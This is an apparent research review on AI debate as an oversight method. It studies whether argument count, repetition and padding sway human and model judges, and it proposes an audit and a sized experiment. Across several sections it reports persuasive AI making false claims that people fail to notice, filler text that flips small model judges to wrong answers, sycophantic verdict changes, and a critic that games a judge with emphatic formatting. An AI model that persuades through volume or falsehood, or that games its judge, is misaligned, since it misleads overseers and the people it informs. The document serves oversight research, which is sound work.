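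A debater who quotes three articles based on one laboratory's results can mislead a judge in the same way. The remedy in the experiment suggests that an opponent, or an overseer's software, could counter this by listing the original source behind each argument. They could do this without judging whether the source is right.

### Three arguments or nine

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested whether the number of arguments alone persuades people. According to the Rotman School of Management's summary of the study, they compared messages with three and nine arguments, either strong or weak, for readers with much or little at stake. By the same account, nine arguments persuaded readers with little at stake more than three did, even when the arguments were weak. Readers with much at stake found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three, but nine weak ones less persuasive than three.

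Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people learn a rule that "length implies strength". The rule is reasonable where strong cases tend to come with more detail, but it fails when a text is padded, as the output of Kenton and colleagues' critic was when it had no word limit. Nine arguments also usually take more words than three, so uninvolved readers may have judged by length rather than by the number of arguments.

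A later experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, again compared nine arguments with three. To make sure that the involved students cared, the researchers let them vote on the questions in their final exam. The arguments were of moderate quality, and neither their number nor the students' involvement had a significant main effect. If the 1984 pattern held, nine arguments should still have persuaded the uninvolved students more than three, so the result is some evidence against a general rule that more arguments are better. When other researchers varied the numbers of strong and weak arguments in one message, the weak ones reduced its overall effect, although earlier tests of this idea had given conflicting results.

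This research doesn't establish that attentive judges can tell good arguments from bad ones. Petty and Cacioppo defined a strong message as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts when people think about it (*A Normative And Empirical Approach*, 2002), so it is close to true by definition that strong messages persuade people who think about them. According to *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, "quality" also mixes two things, which Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken separate in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* as how desirable a policy's effects would be and how probable they are. An argument for exams might count as strong because it promises higher salaries, even if its evidence is no better than that of a weak argument that promises something dull. A judge deciding whether a claim is true needs to assess the evidence,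 and the appeal of the promised benefits doesn't help with that.

### New arguments and familiar ones

When people who broadly agree discuss an issue, their opinions usually become more extreme. Persuasive-arguments theory, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s, attributes this to the arguments they learn from one another. As Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) explain in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, each issue has a pool of possible arguments, and each person begins with a sample from it. People mostly voice arguments for the side they already favour, so everyone hears more arguments for that side and moves towards it. On this theory, discussion should change opinions little if all the members already know the same arguments.

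Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, tested how much novelty matters using choice dilemmas. In these, participants advise an imaginary person who is choosing, typically between a safe option and a riskier one with a better possible outcome. Participants found valid, novel arguments more persuasive than valid but obvious ones or novel but invalid ones. When they read a set of valid arguments, their opinions moved in the direction the novel ones favoured.

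An argument counted as novel here if the reader was unlikely to have considered it already. An argument that is new to the transcript may not meet this standard, since a debater's tenth argument may be unlike the previous nine and still be the first one the judge thought of. Measures that compare each turn with earlier turns, such as Lai's prior-argument similarity, can't detect whether the judge had already thought of an argument.

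*Silent minority* reports a more direct test of old against new information, and the result went against the theory. Participants gave their opinion of Donald Trump and read nine pieces of information about him, six of them unfavourable. They then joined an online chat in which most people disliked Trump. Some of the other members were working for the experimenters, and discussed either information the participant had just read or only new information. The new information did not polarise opinions more than the familiar information did. The only participants who became more extreme were those in the minority who heard the familiar information. These results may not generalise, because many people have firm opinions of Trump and being outnumbered may itself make someone hold their view more strongly.

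Brauer and colleagues found that people can also polarise themselves by repeating their own views. They formed 35 groups of four students who agreed on five political issues. The students met in pairs and took thirty-second turns to speak, scheduled so that some stated an opinion six times and others never did. The more often students stated an opinion, the more extreme it became, especially in groups whose members borrowed one another's arguments. In a second experiment, the effect was larger in groups told to reuse each other's arguments than in groups told not to.

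This finding applies better to judges who discuss a debate with one another than to judges who only read it, since readers don't state a view repeatedly. It may help explain why discussion made Carro and colleagues' judges more confident without making them clearly more accurate.

### More of one kind, or different kinds

Few persuasion experiments vary the pattern of reasoning. Work by Hans Hoeken and Lettica Hustinx from 2009 comes closest to testing schemes. Statistics persuaded readers more than a single case did when the argument generalised from the evidence. When the argument was an analogy, a closely similar case did about as well as statistics. The same evidence can apparently be more or less persuasive depending on the scheme, as we would expect if readers ask something like the right critical questions. But these results concern the strength of individual arguments, so they don't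 show whether adding an argument from a second scheme persuades people more than adding another from the first.

Weaver and colleagues' Napster experiment happens to come close to adding instances while holding the scheme fixed. Its three comments gave these reasons for choosing an outside chief executive: experience of running a business, help in growing the company, and a fresh perspective. In Walton's terms, all three are arguments from good consequences, but each makes a new claim. Readers of all three were more willing to recommend an outsider than readers of one. Whether the comments came from one employee or three made no difference to their recommendations.

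So new claims under one scheme may be enough to move people, though familiarity with the conclusion could also have contributed. The experiment had only sixty participants. It also had no group that read three arguments under different schemes, so we can't tell whether varying the scheme has an effect of its own.

### Thirty-seven claims in one conversation

More recent evidence about the number of arguments comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In three of them, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

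The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours using a coaching tool to study the AI that had beaten them, but they didn't become reliably more persuasive.

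Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI won by supplying more information, so they made some of the models write about as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. In the table, the debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported effect of coaching, an increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%.

| Persuader | Words per message | Checkable claims per conversation | Change in opinion, compared with control |
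|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | about 3 | 8.3 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | about 5 | 9.7 points |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | about 12 | about 10 points |
| AI without limits | 294 | about 37 | about 14 points |

The limit removed the AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters, which is good evidence that its lead depended on how much it could write and how fast. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims mattered, because the limited AI also wrote far fewer words and gave people more time to think between messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues put claims and words in the same statistical model, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. Across thirteen conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same.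 The table also shows that the limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, yet persuaded people no better.

These claims were statements that an automated system extracted and could check against the web. The count covers facts rather than separate reasons, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not sort them by argumentation scheme. An AI arguing for lower speed limits could cite casualty figures from six cities and make six checkable claims. All six would be new evidence to most readers, but they would support one reason through one pattern of argument. This kind of repetition is likely because the researchers prompted the models to persuade by providing information. That strategy had worked best in earlier experiments in which, according to the UK AI Security Institute, 19 models used eight strategies on 707 issues. "More information" therefore means more claims,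 and probably many instances of a few schemes.

Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't show why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little support, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader, or readers might simply take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Two of their results are relevant but don't settle the question. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). This fits persuasion by new information, but people who know little may also rely more on the length of a case. Opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders'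 had fallen from 7.3 to a level no longer distinguishable from zero.

The results on accuracy are worse for oversight. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people felt they had learned as much from them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Each person talked to a single persuader, as a judge does in consultancy, so nobody else was there to point out the false claims. A debate would add an opponent, but refuting a claim usually takes longer than making one, so an opponent with the same word limit could answer only a few of the thirty-seven claims.

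## Whether more arguments, or repeated ones, move model judges

Meaningless filler can also help persuade a small model judge to abandon a correct answer. Stronger models that are shown both sides respond only slightly to the number of arguments, and some tend to favour the side that makes fewer.

### Fifteen hard cases and twenty judges

Suttle and Lillis came closest to linking the verdict to the kinds of argument a judge reads. They chose fifteen appeal cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, so competent lawyers had disagreed about all of them and there was no agreed right answer. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates and wrote submissions of at most 300 words for each side. A judge model then read the facts, the legal question and one submission from each side, reasoned step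 by step and named the winner. The advocates never answered each other, so the procedure was closer to double consultancy than to debate.

The twenty judges included large and small models, most tested with two amounts of reasoning. They gave about 24,000 verdicts. When the advocates were most unequal, the stronger one won between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge. To find out why some submissions did better, Suttle and Lillis had Claude Sonnet 4.5 count the arguments in each one. They also had it label the first, last and main arguments as text, purpose, systemic or precedent, the four types they had adapted from MacCormick.

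The number of arguments an advocate made predicted their success with 12 of the 20 judges. Ten of these judges favoured advocates who made more arguments, and two favoured those who made fewer. The table gives examples, with odds calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| Judge | Change in the odds of winning per extra argument | How often the side with more arguments won |
|---|---|---|
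| Qwen3 (four set-ups) | +38% to +39% | 55% to 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (two) | +16% to +17% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 (two) | −3% to −6% | 46% to 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (two) | −14% to −21% | 43% to 45% |

A simpler test of whether the side with more arguments won more often gave a significant result for eight judges. Only seven judges had significant results on both tests. The effect is therefore clear for the Qwen and Gemini judges but doubtful for several others.

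Using several types of argument mattered even less. It made a significant difference for only three judges, who chose advocates with more than one type about 3% to 4% more often than expected. Chance would produce about one significant result in every twenty tests. But Claude's labels were also too unreliable to rule out a larger effect. They matched human labels for about 70% of first arguments, 60% of last arguments and 50% of main ones. If those errors were independent, a submission that used a single type throughout would get three matching labels only about a fifth of the time, so most of the submissions that seemed varied could have used just one type.

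### Why the counts are hard to interpret

Nobody varied the number of arguments while keeping the rest of a submission the same. If one party has a clear statute, a helpful precedent and a sensible policy on its side, and the other has only a policy argument, the first party's advocates will make more arguments and win more often, even before a judge who ignores the number. Suttle and Lillis give a similar warning about types of argument. Submissions that relied mainly on the purpose of a law did worse than those that relied on its text, but advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them.

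The identity of the advocate may also distort the results. Claude made the most arguments, 4.3 per submission on average, and Gemini made the fewest, 3.5, so a Gemini judge that simply liked Gemini's style would seem to prefer fewer arguments. The number of arguments also can't explain why some advocates were so much more persuasive than others. GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive and GPT-4o the least, but they made almost the same number of arguments (3.8 and 3.7). Claude and Gemini were about equally persuasive, even though Claude made more arguments.

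It is unclear what Claude was counting. Two research assistants counted the arguments in the same fifty submissions, using a shared definition of an argument as a freestanding point that directly supports the advocate's position. They agreed on the number for only one submission. Suppose an advocate writes that a law on vehicles covers electric scooters because people ordinarily call them vehicles and because another section of the law does too. One annotator might count a single argument about the word "vehicle", while another might count two, one from the text and one from the legal system, and so record more variety as well as more arguments.

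This would matter less if both annotators ranked the submissions in the same order, and one did consistently count fewer arguments than the other. Claude's counts also correlated with the final human counts at 0.55, so they weren't arbitrary. Random errors in the counts would usually make a real effect look smaller than it is. The larger problem is that even a researcher who found a strong effect couldn't tell a debater or debate designer what to add or remove.

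### Giving advocates the real arguments

Suttle and Lillis also ran a test that did change the content. They gave some advocates a summary of the arguments both sides had made in the real case, and each of these advocates competed against a copy of itself that had seen only the facts and the legal question. They used GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as advocates and four models as judges, with about a hundred trials for each combination.

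The advocate with the real arguments won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge. The advantage was statistically significant in only one, where GPT-4o argued before a DeepSeek judge and won 68% of the time. On average, GPT-4o won 61% of its trials with the real arguments and GPT-5.1 won 54%. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight wins out of eight would happen by chance about once in 250 times. That figure overstates the evidence if the four judges read the same submissions, because one unusually good submission could then win before all four.

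The result still suggests that an advocate's arguments have some effect on these judges, whatever the style. The weaker advocate seems to have gained more, as expected if GPT-5.1 had already thought of most of the lawyers' points. But the effect is much smaller than the gap between the best and worst advocates, so access to the lawyers' arguments explains only part of that gap. The judges may also have responded to features that lawyers don't value. Two law graduates compared pairs of submissions for the same side, and neither rated GPT-4o as the weakest advocate. Their ratings are weak evidence, though, because they agreed on the better submission in only 100 of 180 pairs.

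### Padding a message to another model

A separate experiment in *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested length and repetition directly. One small model, Hunyuan-7B, argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which had already answered correctly, read the argument and answered again. Hunyuan writes out its reasoning before its message, so the researchers could include that reasoning, omit it or replace it.

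| Added to the persuader's argument | Correct answers that changed to the persuader's wrong one |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens (words and fragments) of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

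The persuader's reasoning raised its success rate by 19.5 points, and padding of the same length raised it by 16, so most of the reasoning's apparent benefit could have come from its length. To check this, the researchers also added fixed amounts of text.

| Added text | 20 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 47.0% | 55.6% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
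| Repeated conclusion | 62.3% | 68.4% | 77.1% |

Twenty tokens of padding had almost no effect, but a thousand raised success by more than 21 points. Stating the conclusion once, which takes roughly twenty tokens, by itself raised success by 16 points.

The apparent effect of repetition in the conclusion row could come from length, because each repetition also made the message longer. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by keeping the added text at 362 tokens, stating the conclusion between one and ten times and filling the rest with padding. With one statement, the persuader succeeded 73% to 74% of the time, depending on where the statement appeared, and with ten it also succeeded 73% to 74% of the time. Repeating the conclusion was therefore no more persuasive than adding the same amount of padding.

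The results of *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) are compatible with this. Four small models read a simulated news feed in which one statement appeared five times, then rated that statement and some new ones. Gemma-3-4B rated the repeated statement as truer than the new ones. Qwen2.5-7B, the model that changed its answers in the padding experiment, rated repeated statements higher on truth, importance, sentiment and interest. Llama-3.1-8B rated them only slightly truer, and repetition had no effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. The experiment compared five appearances with none, so a single appearance might have had the same effect.

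Padding may also work more by distracting the model than by convincing it. The padding came between the question and the model's reply, which had to be a single letter with no explanation. The model may lose track of the question and copy the last answer in its input. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D, which could also have affected the success rates. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two options, the rates changed but the pattern across models remained.

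The content of the added text could still matter more than its length. When the researchers replaced Hunyuan's reasoning with Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning about the same question, success fell to 32.4%, below the rate with no added text. They attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. A more encouraging possibility is that Gemini, while preparing to defend the wrong answer, sometimes wrote down why that answer was wrong. Either way, Qwen2.5-7B must have responded to what the text said, since almost any other added text made it easier to persuade.

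### Length, repetition and content for different judges

In the padding experiment, length had a large effect, stating the conclusion once had a further effect, and repeating it had no additional effect. The legal experiment capped every submission at 300 words, so an advocate who made more arguments had less room for each. This may be why extra arguments helped so little, and why they could even hurt an advocate whose judge wanted the main point developed properly.

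The padding results probably overstate what filler would do in a debate. They come from one pair of small, old models, and the model that changed its answers was shown only one side, while the legal judges could compare two submissions and reason before they decided. Reasoning does seem to help. Zhao and colleagues found that turning on models' reasoning mode made them 3.4 points less likely to accept a wrong answer when the persuader's reasoning was hidden, and 10.4 points when it was visible. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, a 2025 study that had models rank arguments, found that step-by-step prompts and worked examples reduced a bias related to length.

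Stronger models were also harder to persuade. In Zhao and colleagues' wider comparison, the ability of the model being persuaded mattered much more than that of the persuader. When Suttle and Lillis gave each judge a single argument against the verdict it had reached on its own, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict 7% to 11% of the time, GPT-5.1 17% to 19%, and Qwen3-32B 81% to 93%.

When it hears two opposing submissions, however, a weak judge can seem harder to sway than it is. GPT-5-nano, with its reasoning set to the minimum, changed its verdict 82% of the time after a single opposing argument. But when it heard both sides, the quality of the advocates affected it less than it affected any other judge. It apparently could not tell which submission was better, since reversing their order changed 58% of its verdicts. For the Gemini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet judges, the figure was 11% to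 18%. A researcher who found that extra arguments had no effect on a judge would therefore need to check whether good arguments did affect it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong judge, changed its verdict 11% to 18% of the time when it read an opposing argument afresh, but 55% to 66% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A judge that announces a verdict after every turn of a debate could be swayed in the same way.

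### Telling judges not to count an argument twice

The simplest defence is to tell the judge to ignore repetition. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used six AI judges for sixty policy debates. Their prompt told the judges, "Do not give credit for the same argument multiple times." Prasad and Nguyen were studying the debaters' confidence, and they didn't compare judges with and without this rule. The judges were unreliable even with a long list of instructions. All six agreed in only 38% of the debates, and the side opposing the motion won 72% of all the debates, although the researchers had tried to choose balanced topics.

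Zhao and colleagues tested a more general warning, which told models to examine a message's logic and evidence and look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims. It made several models harder to persuade. But every message in the test argued for a wrong answer, so a model that ignored all arguments would have got a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that the warning may also prevent useful changes of mind.

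A rule against double-counting is harder for a judge to follow, because the judge must first recognise which arguments are the same. That can be hard, as the research assistants' disagreement about 49 of 50 submissions shows. A judge could also identify every restatement in a transcript and still be swayed by them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports a similar failure in models that were given proposed answers to logic problems. Models that correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when they had to solve the problem themselves.

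The closest test of such a rule used reports instead of arguments. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt explained how the reports arose, so the researchers could calculate exactly how confident a model should be. They then added an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source.

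This instruction is right if a source's three reports are copies of one another, but following it discards evidence if their errors are independent, as with three separate experiments by one laboratory. Starting from even odds, three such independent reports that agree justify 86% confidence, while one justifies 65%.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases where the reports had independent errors. Their answers were almost exactly right without it but typically off by about 21 percentage points with it. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule in only 165 of these cases, but its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were copies.

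A judge told to count each source once might therefore resist a debater who restates one expert's opinion three times, but also undervalue a debater who cites three separate experiments by that expert. Shao and colleagues also tried grouping the reports by source without telling the models how to count them. They detected no difference between the effect of grouping on copies and its effect on reports with independent errors.

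## How a direct test could be run

Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that labels the argumentation schemes in AI debates and links them to the verdicts of human judges. Some studies have done part of this. Li and colleagues label schemes in debate speeches, but they use the labels to help a system write new speeches. Suttle and Lillis link types of argument to verdicts, but their judges are models, and they say that strong causal claims would need further experiments. Two other studies apply broader labels to arguments from outside AI debate. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), a model marks whether each reply appeals to reason, emotion or credibility. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) uses six strategies, such as attacking someone's reputation. Its data include 3,939 records of how far a reader agreed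 with a claim before and after reading one argument about it.

The direct test proposed here, which nobody has yet run, would combine these methods in two parts. First, an audit would count what is new in each turn of existing debates. Then an experiment would give judges one kind of new content at a time and measure the effect on their verdicts.

The audit can't replace the experiment, because debaters may produce more new material when a question is hard. Ji scored 3,000 rationales from fact-checking panels and found that the more new information a rationale contained, the less likely it was to be correct, though the correlation was weak (about −0.2). Ji suggests that new material is more common in difficult cases. A researcher who only counted new arguments could therefore conclude that they harm judges even if they help.

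### Auditing a transcript

Two extraction models should first independently divide each turn into argument units. When Lai tried this on debates about 30 motions, the models found similar numbers of units per English turn (3.84 and 3.59), but the first left the reasoning behind the claim blank in 33% of units and the second in only 1%. An annotator can hardly name a pattern of reasoning when the reasoning is blank, but an extractor that always fills it in may supply reasoning the debater never gave. People should therefore check a sample of units against the transcript. They also need a rule for where one unit ends and the next begins, such as treating two reasons as separate units if a judge could reject one and still accept the other.

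Next, each unit needs three labels, for its claim, its scheme and the source of its evidence. A different annotator or model should assign each label without seeing the others, because someone who notices a new source may be too ready to see a new scheme as well. Henselmans and colleagues list thirteen common schemes, with about forty-five others to fall back on. They chose the thirteen for moral dilemmas, so a debate about science would need some changes, such as replacing argument from distress with argument from sign. The list also needs a "none of these" option. The labelling model should not be one of the debaters or judges. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* takes the same precaution.

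Sources are the easiest of the three to record if the debaters cite them. The prompt used by Rahman and colleagues told debaters to mark key evidence and give web addresses, which a program can collect. Someone still has to trace each page to its origin, because two news articles about one experiment count as one source. The prompt also told debaters to prefer sources they hadn't used in earlier rounds, so a count of new sources in those debates would partly measure how well the models followed that instruction.

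People then label a sample without knowing which turn each unit came from. About 250 units are enough to estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within five percentage points. The audit needs about 250 from early turns and another 250 from late ones, since accuracy may fall as a debate goes on. At least two people should label each unit. Suttle and Lillis had two research assistants sort arguments into four types, and their kappa was only 0.42 to 0.49. The first author then chose between the two labels wherever they differed. It would be safer to keep both sets of labels and check whether the main result holds under each.

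To check whether a claim is new to the debate, researchers can use prior-argument similarity to find the closest earlier claims, then have a person or a strong model decide whether the later claim is new. They can also compare the debate with the output of a single model that has no opponent. They ask this model for the best case for each answer, at the same total length as the debate, and repeat the request several times. If a debater makes a new point in turn five but the single model makes it in nine out of ten attempts, the point is new to the transcript, but the judge could have gotten it without a debate.

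Finally, the audit reports the number of new claims, schemes and sources in each turn alongside the number expected by chance. For schemes, the filling-up formula calculates that number from how often each scheme appears at the same stage of other debates. If it predicts 1.9 new schemes for a turn and the debaters use two, the turn has about as many as expected by chance. For claims, Lai measured how similar each one was to claims from the same stage of debates on other motions, which shows how similar unrelated claims can be. Sources have no obvious chance level, so the best benchmark is the number in the single model's text.

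One debate per question is too few because results can vary between runs. Lai generated debates on ten motions three times each. On one motion, the difference in similarity between the Chinese and English debates was 0.102 in the first run, then 0.020 and 0.024 in the next two.

### One round of debate, labelled

The debate about supersonic passenger flights from Carro and colleagues' experiment makes a short example. In the first round, Debater 1 defends the true statement, that an American ban held back an existing market, and Debater 2 the false one, that the government only funded research and then gave up. They wrote these speeches at the same time, so neither could answer the other. One reasonable labelling looks like this:

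| Unit | Claim | Scheme | Evidence | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Supersonic passenger flight worked | Example | Concorde entered service in 1976 | Claim, scheme, evidence |
| 1b | The American ban held back a working market | Cause to effect | The ban of 1973, prompted by sonic booms | Claim, scheme, evidence |
| 1c | The United States can't have found such flights unworkable | Failed prediction | Concorde again | Claim, scheme |
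| 2a | Reliable supersonic passenger flight was out of reach | Evidence to hypothesis | American research programmes, without details | Claim, scheme, evidence |
| 2b | There was no ban, because there was nothing to ban | None of these | None | Claim |
| 2c | The government changed its priorities when the research failed | Evidence to hypothesis | The same programmes | Mostly wording |

Annotators could disagree even about these short speeches. Units 1a and 1c both depend on Concorde having flown, and an annotator could merge them, which would remove one claim and one scheme from the count. Unit 2c adds that priorities changed, so another annotator might call it a partial extension. Neither speech cites a source, so the judge has to take everything in the evidence column on trust.

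Debater 2 also overlooked a good argument. By Debater 1's own dates, the ban came three years before Concorde entered service, so in 1973 there was no supersonic passenger service for it to constrain. If Debater 2 made this argument in a later turn, it would be a new claim under a scheme Debater 2 had not used, based entirely on old evidence, and it would support the wrong answer. That answer is also partly right, since Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. Experts should therefore check every question before the experiment.

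### Five additions to the same debate

In the experiment, every judge of a given question reads the same opening round. One debater then makes an extra speech of one of five kinds, chosen at random. The examples show the core of each speech for Debater 1, but the full speeches would all be the same length.

| Addition | Example |
|---|---|
| Rewording | By 1976 an airliner was carrying passengers faster than sound, so the technology worked. |
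| Same scheme, new evidence | The Soviet Tu-144 also carried passengers, from 1977. |
| New scheme, same evidence | Officials banned these flights because of sonic booms. That is a sign that they expected the aircraft to fly. |
| New scheme, new evidence | A supersonic aircraft crashed on a commercial flight in 2000, which is a sign that airlines were using them. |
| Filler | Supersonic flight has a long history, and many people have taken an interest in it. |

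The extra speech supports the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the other half. Debater 2's new evidence could be the vote of 1971. The researchers should use only true evidence, even when they select it to mislead, and should tell participants the right answer afterwards. They should also show each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, so that neither answer benefits from its position.

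Elasky and colleagues used a simpler version of this method when they tested model judges with and without the later speeches. The speeches made little difference on average, but the debaters chose what to write, so the effect of a useful new claim in one speech could have cancelled out the effect of a misleading claim in another. Controlling the content of the extra speech avoids this problem.

The five groups allow these comparisons:

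| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Filler against an even split | The effect of speaking for longer |
| Rewording against filler | The effect of repeating or clarifying a point |
| New evidence against rewording | The effect of evidence, with the claim it brings |
| New scheme against rewording | The effect of a different pattern of reasoning, with the claim it brings |
| Both new against one new | Whether evidence and scheme add to each other |

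None of these comparisons isolates the effect of new claims, because new claims come with both new evidence and new schemes. Isolating that effect would require a sixth group, whose extra speech draws another claim from the old evidence using the old scheme.

The verdicts give two separate measures. Let $r$ be the share of judges who side with the extra speech when it supports the right answer, and $w$ the share who side with it when it supports the wrong one. Then

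$$\text{persuasion} = \frac{r+w}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{r+(1-w)}{2}.$$

If filler has no effect, persuasion stays at exactly 50%, however accurate the judges are. For example, if 60% of judges are right, 60% side with the speaker who adds filler when that speaker is right and 40% do when that speaker is wrong, which averages to 50%. Any persuasion above 50% therefore comes from the added text.

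Suppose that new evidence gives $r = 70\%$ and $w = 54\%$, so persuasion is 62% and accuracy is 58%. A rewording that gives $r = w = 62\%$ is just as persuasive, but accuracy is only 50%. Both additions help whoever makes them, but only the new evidence helps judges find the truth, which matters more for oversight.

### How many judges the experiment needs

Suppose the true share is $p_1$ in one group and $p_2$ in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

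$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

judges. For a rise from 50% to 58%, this is about 605, or 3,025 for all five groups. The calculation applies to either measure, but eight points of accuracy is the more demanding result, because it requires the gap between $r$ and $w$ to grow by 16 points.

The researchers need about 860 judges per group to compare each of the other four groups with filler, using the standard (Bonferroni) correction for four comparisons. They can use the data more efficiently by combining the two groups that get new evidence and comparing them with the two that get old evidence, either reworded or under a new scheme. With 605 judges per group, this comparison can detect an effect of new evidence of about six points. Testing whether a new scheme works better with new evidence is much harder, because the scheme's effect would have to differ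 by about 11 points between new and old evidence.

Existing studies are much smaller. Carro and colleagues had 80 to 92 people in each condition where individuals judged alone. An experiment with groups of that size has only about an 18% chance of detecting an eight-point difference, and would need a difference of about 21 points to have an 80% chance. They calculated that they needed at least 200 people across ten subgroups, but they assumed a much larger effect, equivalent to a gap of about 25 points between two groups near 50%. Rahman and colleagues' 448 sessions per condition seem closer to 605, but they came from only 68 people. Verdicts from the same person tend to be similar, so these sessions provide less information than verdicts from 448 different people would.

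An experiment with about 3,000 judges is feasible. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments had 6,923 participants in total. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. If the same proportion were removed, 3,025 usable judges would require about 4,100 recruits. Paying each recruit for 15 minutes at £16.93 an hour, the rate Carro and colleagues paid debate judges, would cost about £17,000.

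The test should also use many questions, because if all the judges read the same three debates, one unusually good speech might produce a large effect. With five additions for each side, a set of 100 questions like Carro and colleagues' would produce 1,000 versions, each judged by about three people. The analysis should account for correlation between verdicts on the same question.

### What could go wrong

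Disagreements about where one argument ends and the next begins affect the audit more than the experiment, because in the experiment the researchers decide what the extra speech contains. The audit should therefore report its counts for each extractor, both per unit and per hundred words. If debate seems to bring more new claims than a single model under only one of the extractors, the result is inconclusive.

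Label errors can make an audit show variety that isn't there, and in the experiment they can put a speech in the wrong group. Annotators should label each addition without knowing its intended type, and the researchers should replace any whose type the annotators can't agree on. If a fifth of the new-evidence speeches contained nothing new and had no effect, an eight-point effect would shrink to 6.4 points, and the experiment would need about 950 judges per group to detect it.

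Judges who already know the answer also shrink the measured effect. If a quarter of them know it and ignore the extra speech, the effect falls to six points and the required sample rises to about 1,080 judges per group. Like Carro and colleagues, the researchers could ask judges for their answers before the debate and tell them not to consult outside sources. They could then exclude anyone who is nearly certain, by a rule fixed in advance. They should not ask for a verdict between the opening round and the extra speech, because judges may stick to an answer they have just given.

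A judge may also have thought of an argument before a debater makes it. To check this, the researchers could ask a separate group to read the opening round and list every other reason they can think of. If half of them mention the Tu-144, it is hardly new evidence to people like the judges.

A harder problem will arise if developers start rewarding debaters for using new schemes, since debaters could learn to vary them for show. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments with a weakened judge, the critic learned a similar kind of show, emphasising its claims with bold type and capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. Researchers should therefore keep scheme counts out of the reward and audit debates from models that never trained on those counts. They could also rate how well a debater uses each scheme, as Li and colleagues' system already does. It grades each use from poor to excellent according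 to whether its premises are acceptable and it answers the critical questions. But a debater could learn to exploit that grader too, so people would need to check the ratings regularly.

In the experiment, nobody answers the extra speech. In a real debate, Debater 2 could reply that the Tu-144 was a Soviet aircraft and shows little about the American market. New evidence may therefore persuade judges more in the experiment than it would in a full debate, especially when it supports the wrong answer. A follow-up could add a reply of fixed length to every version and measure how much of each effect remains.
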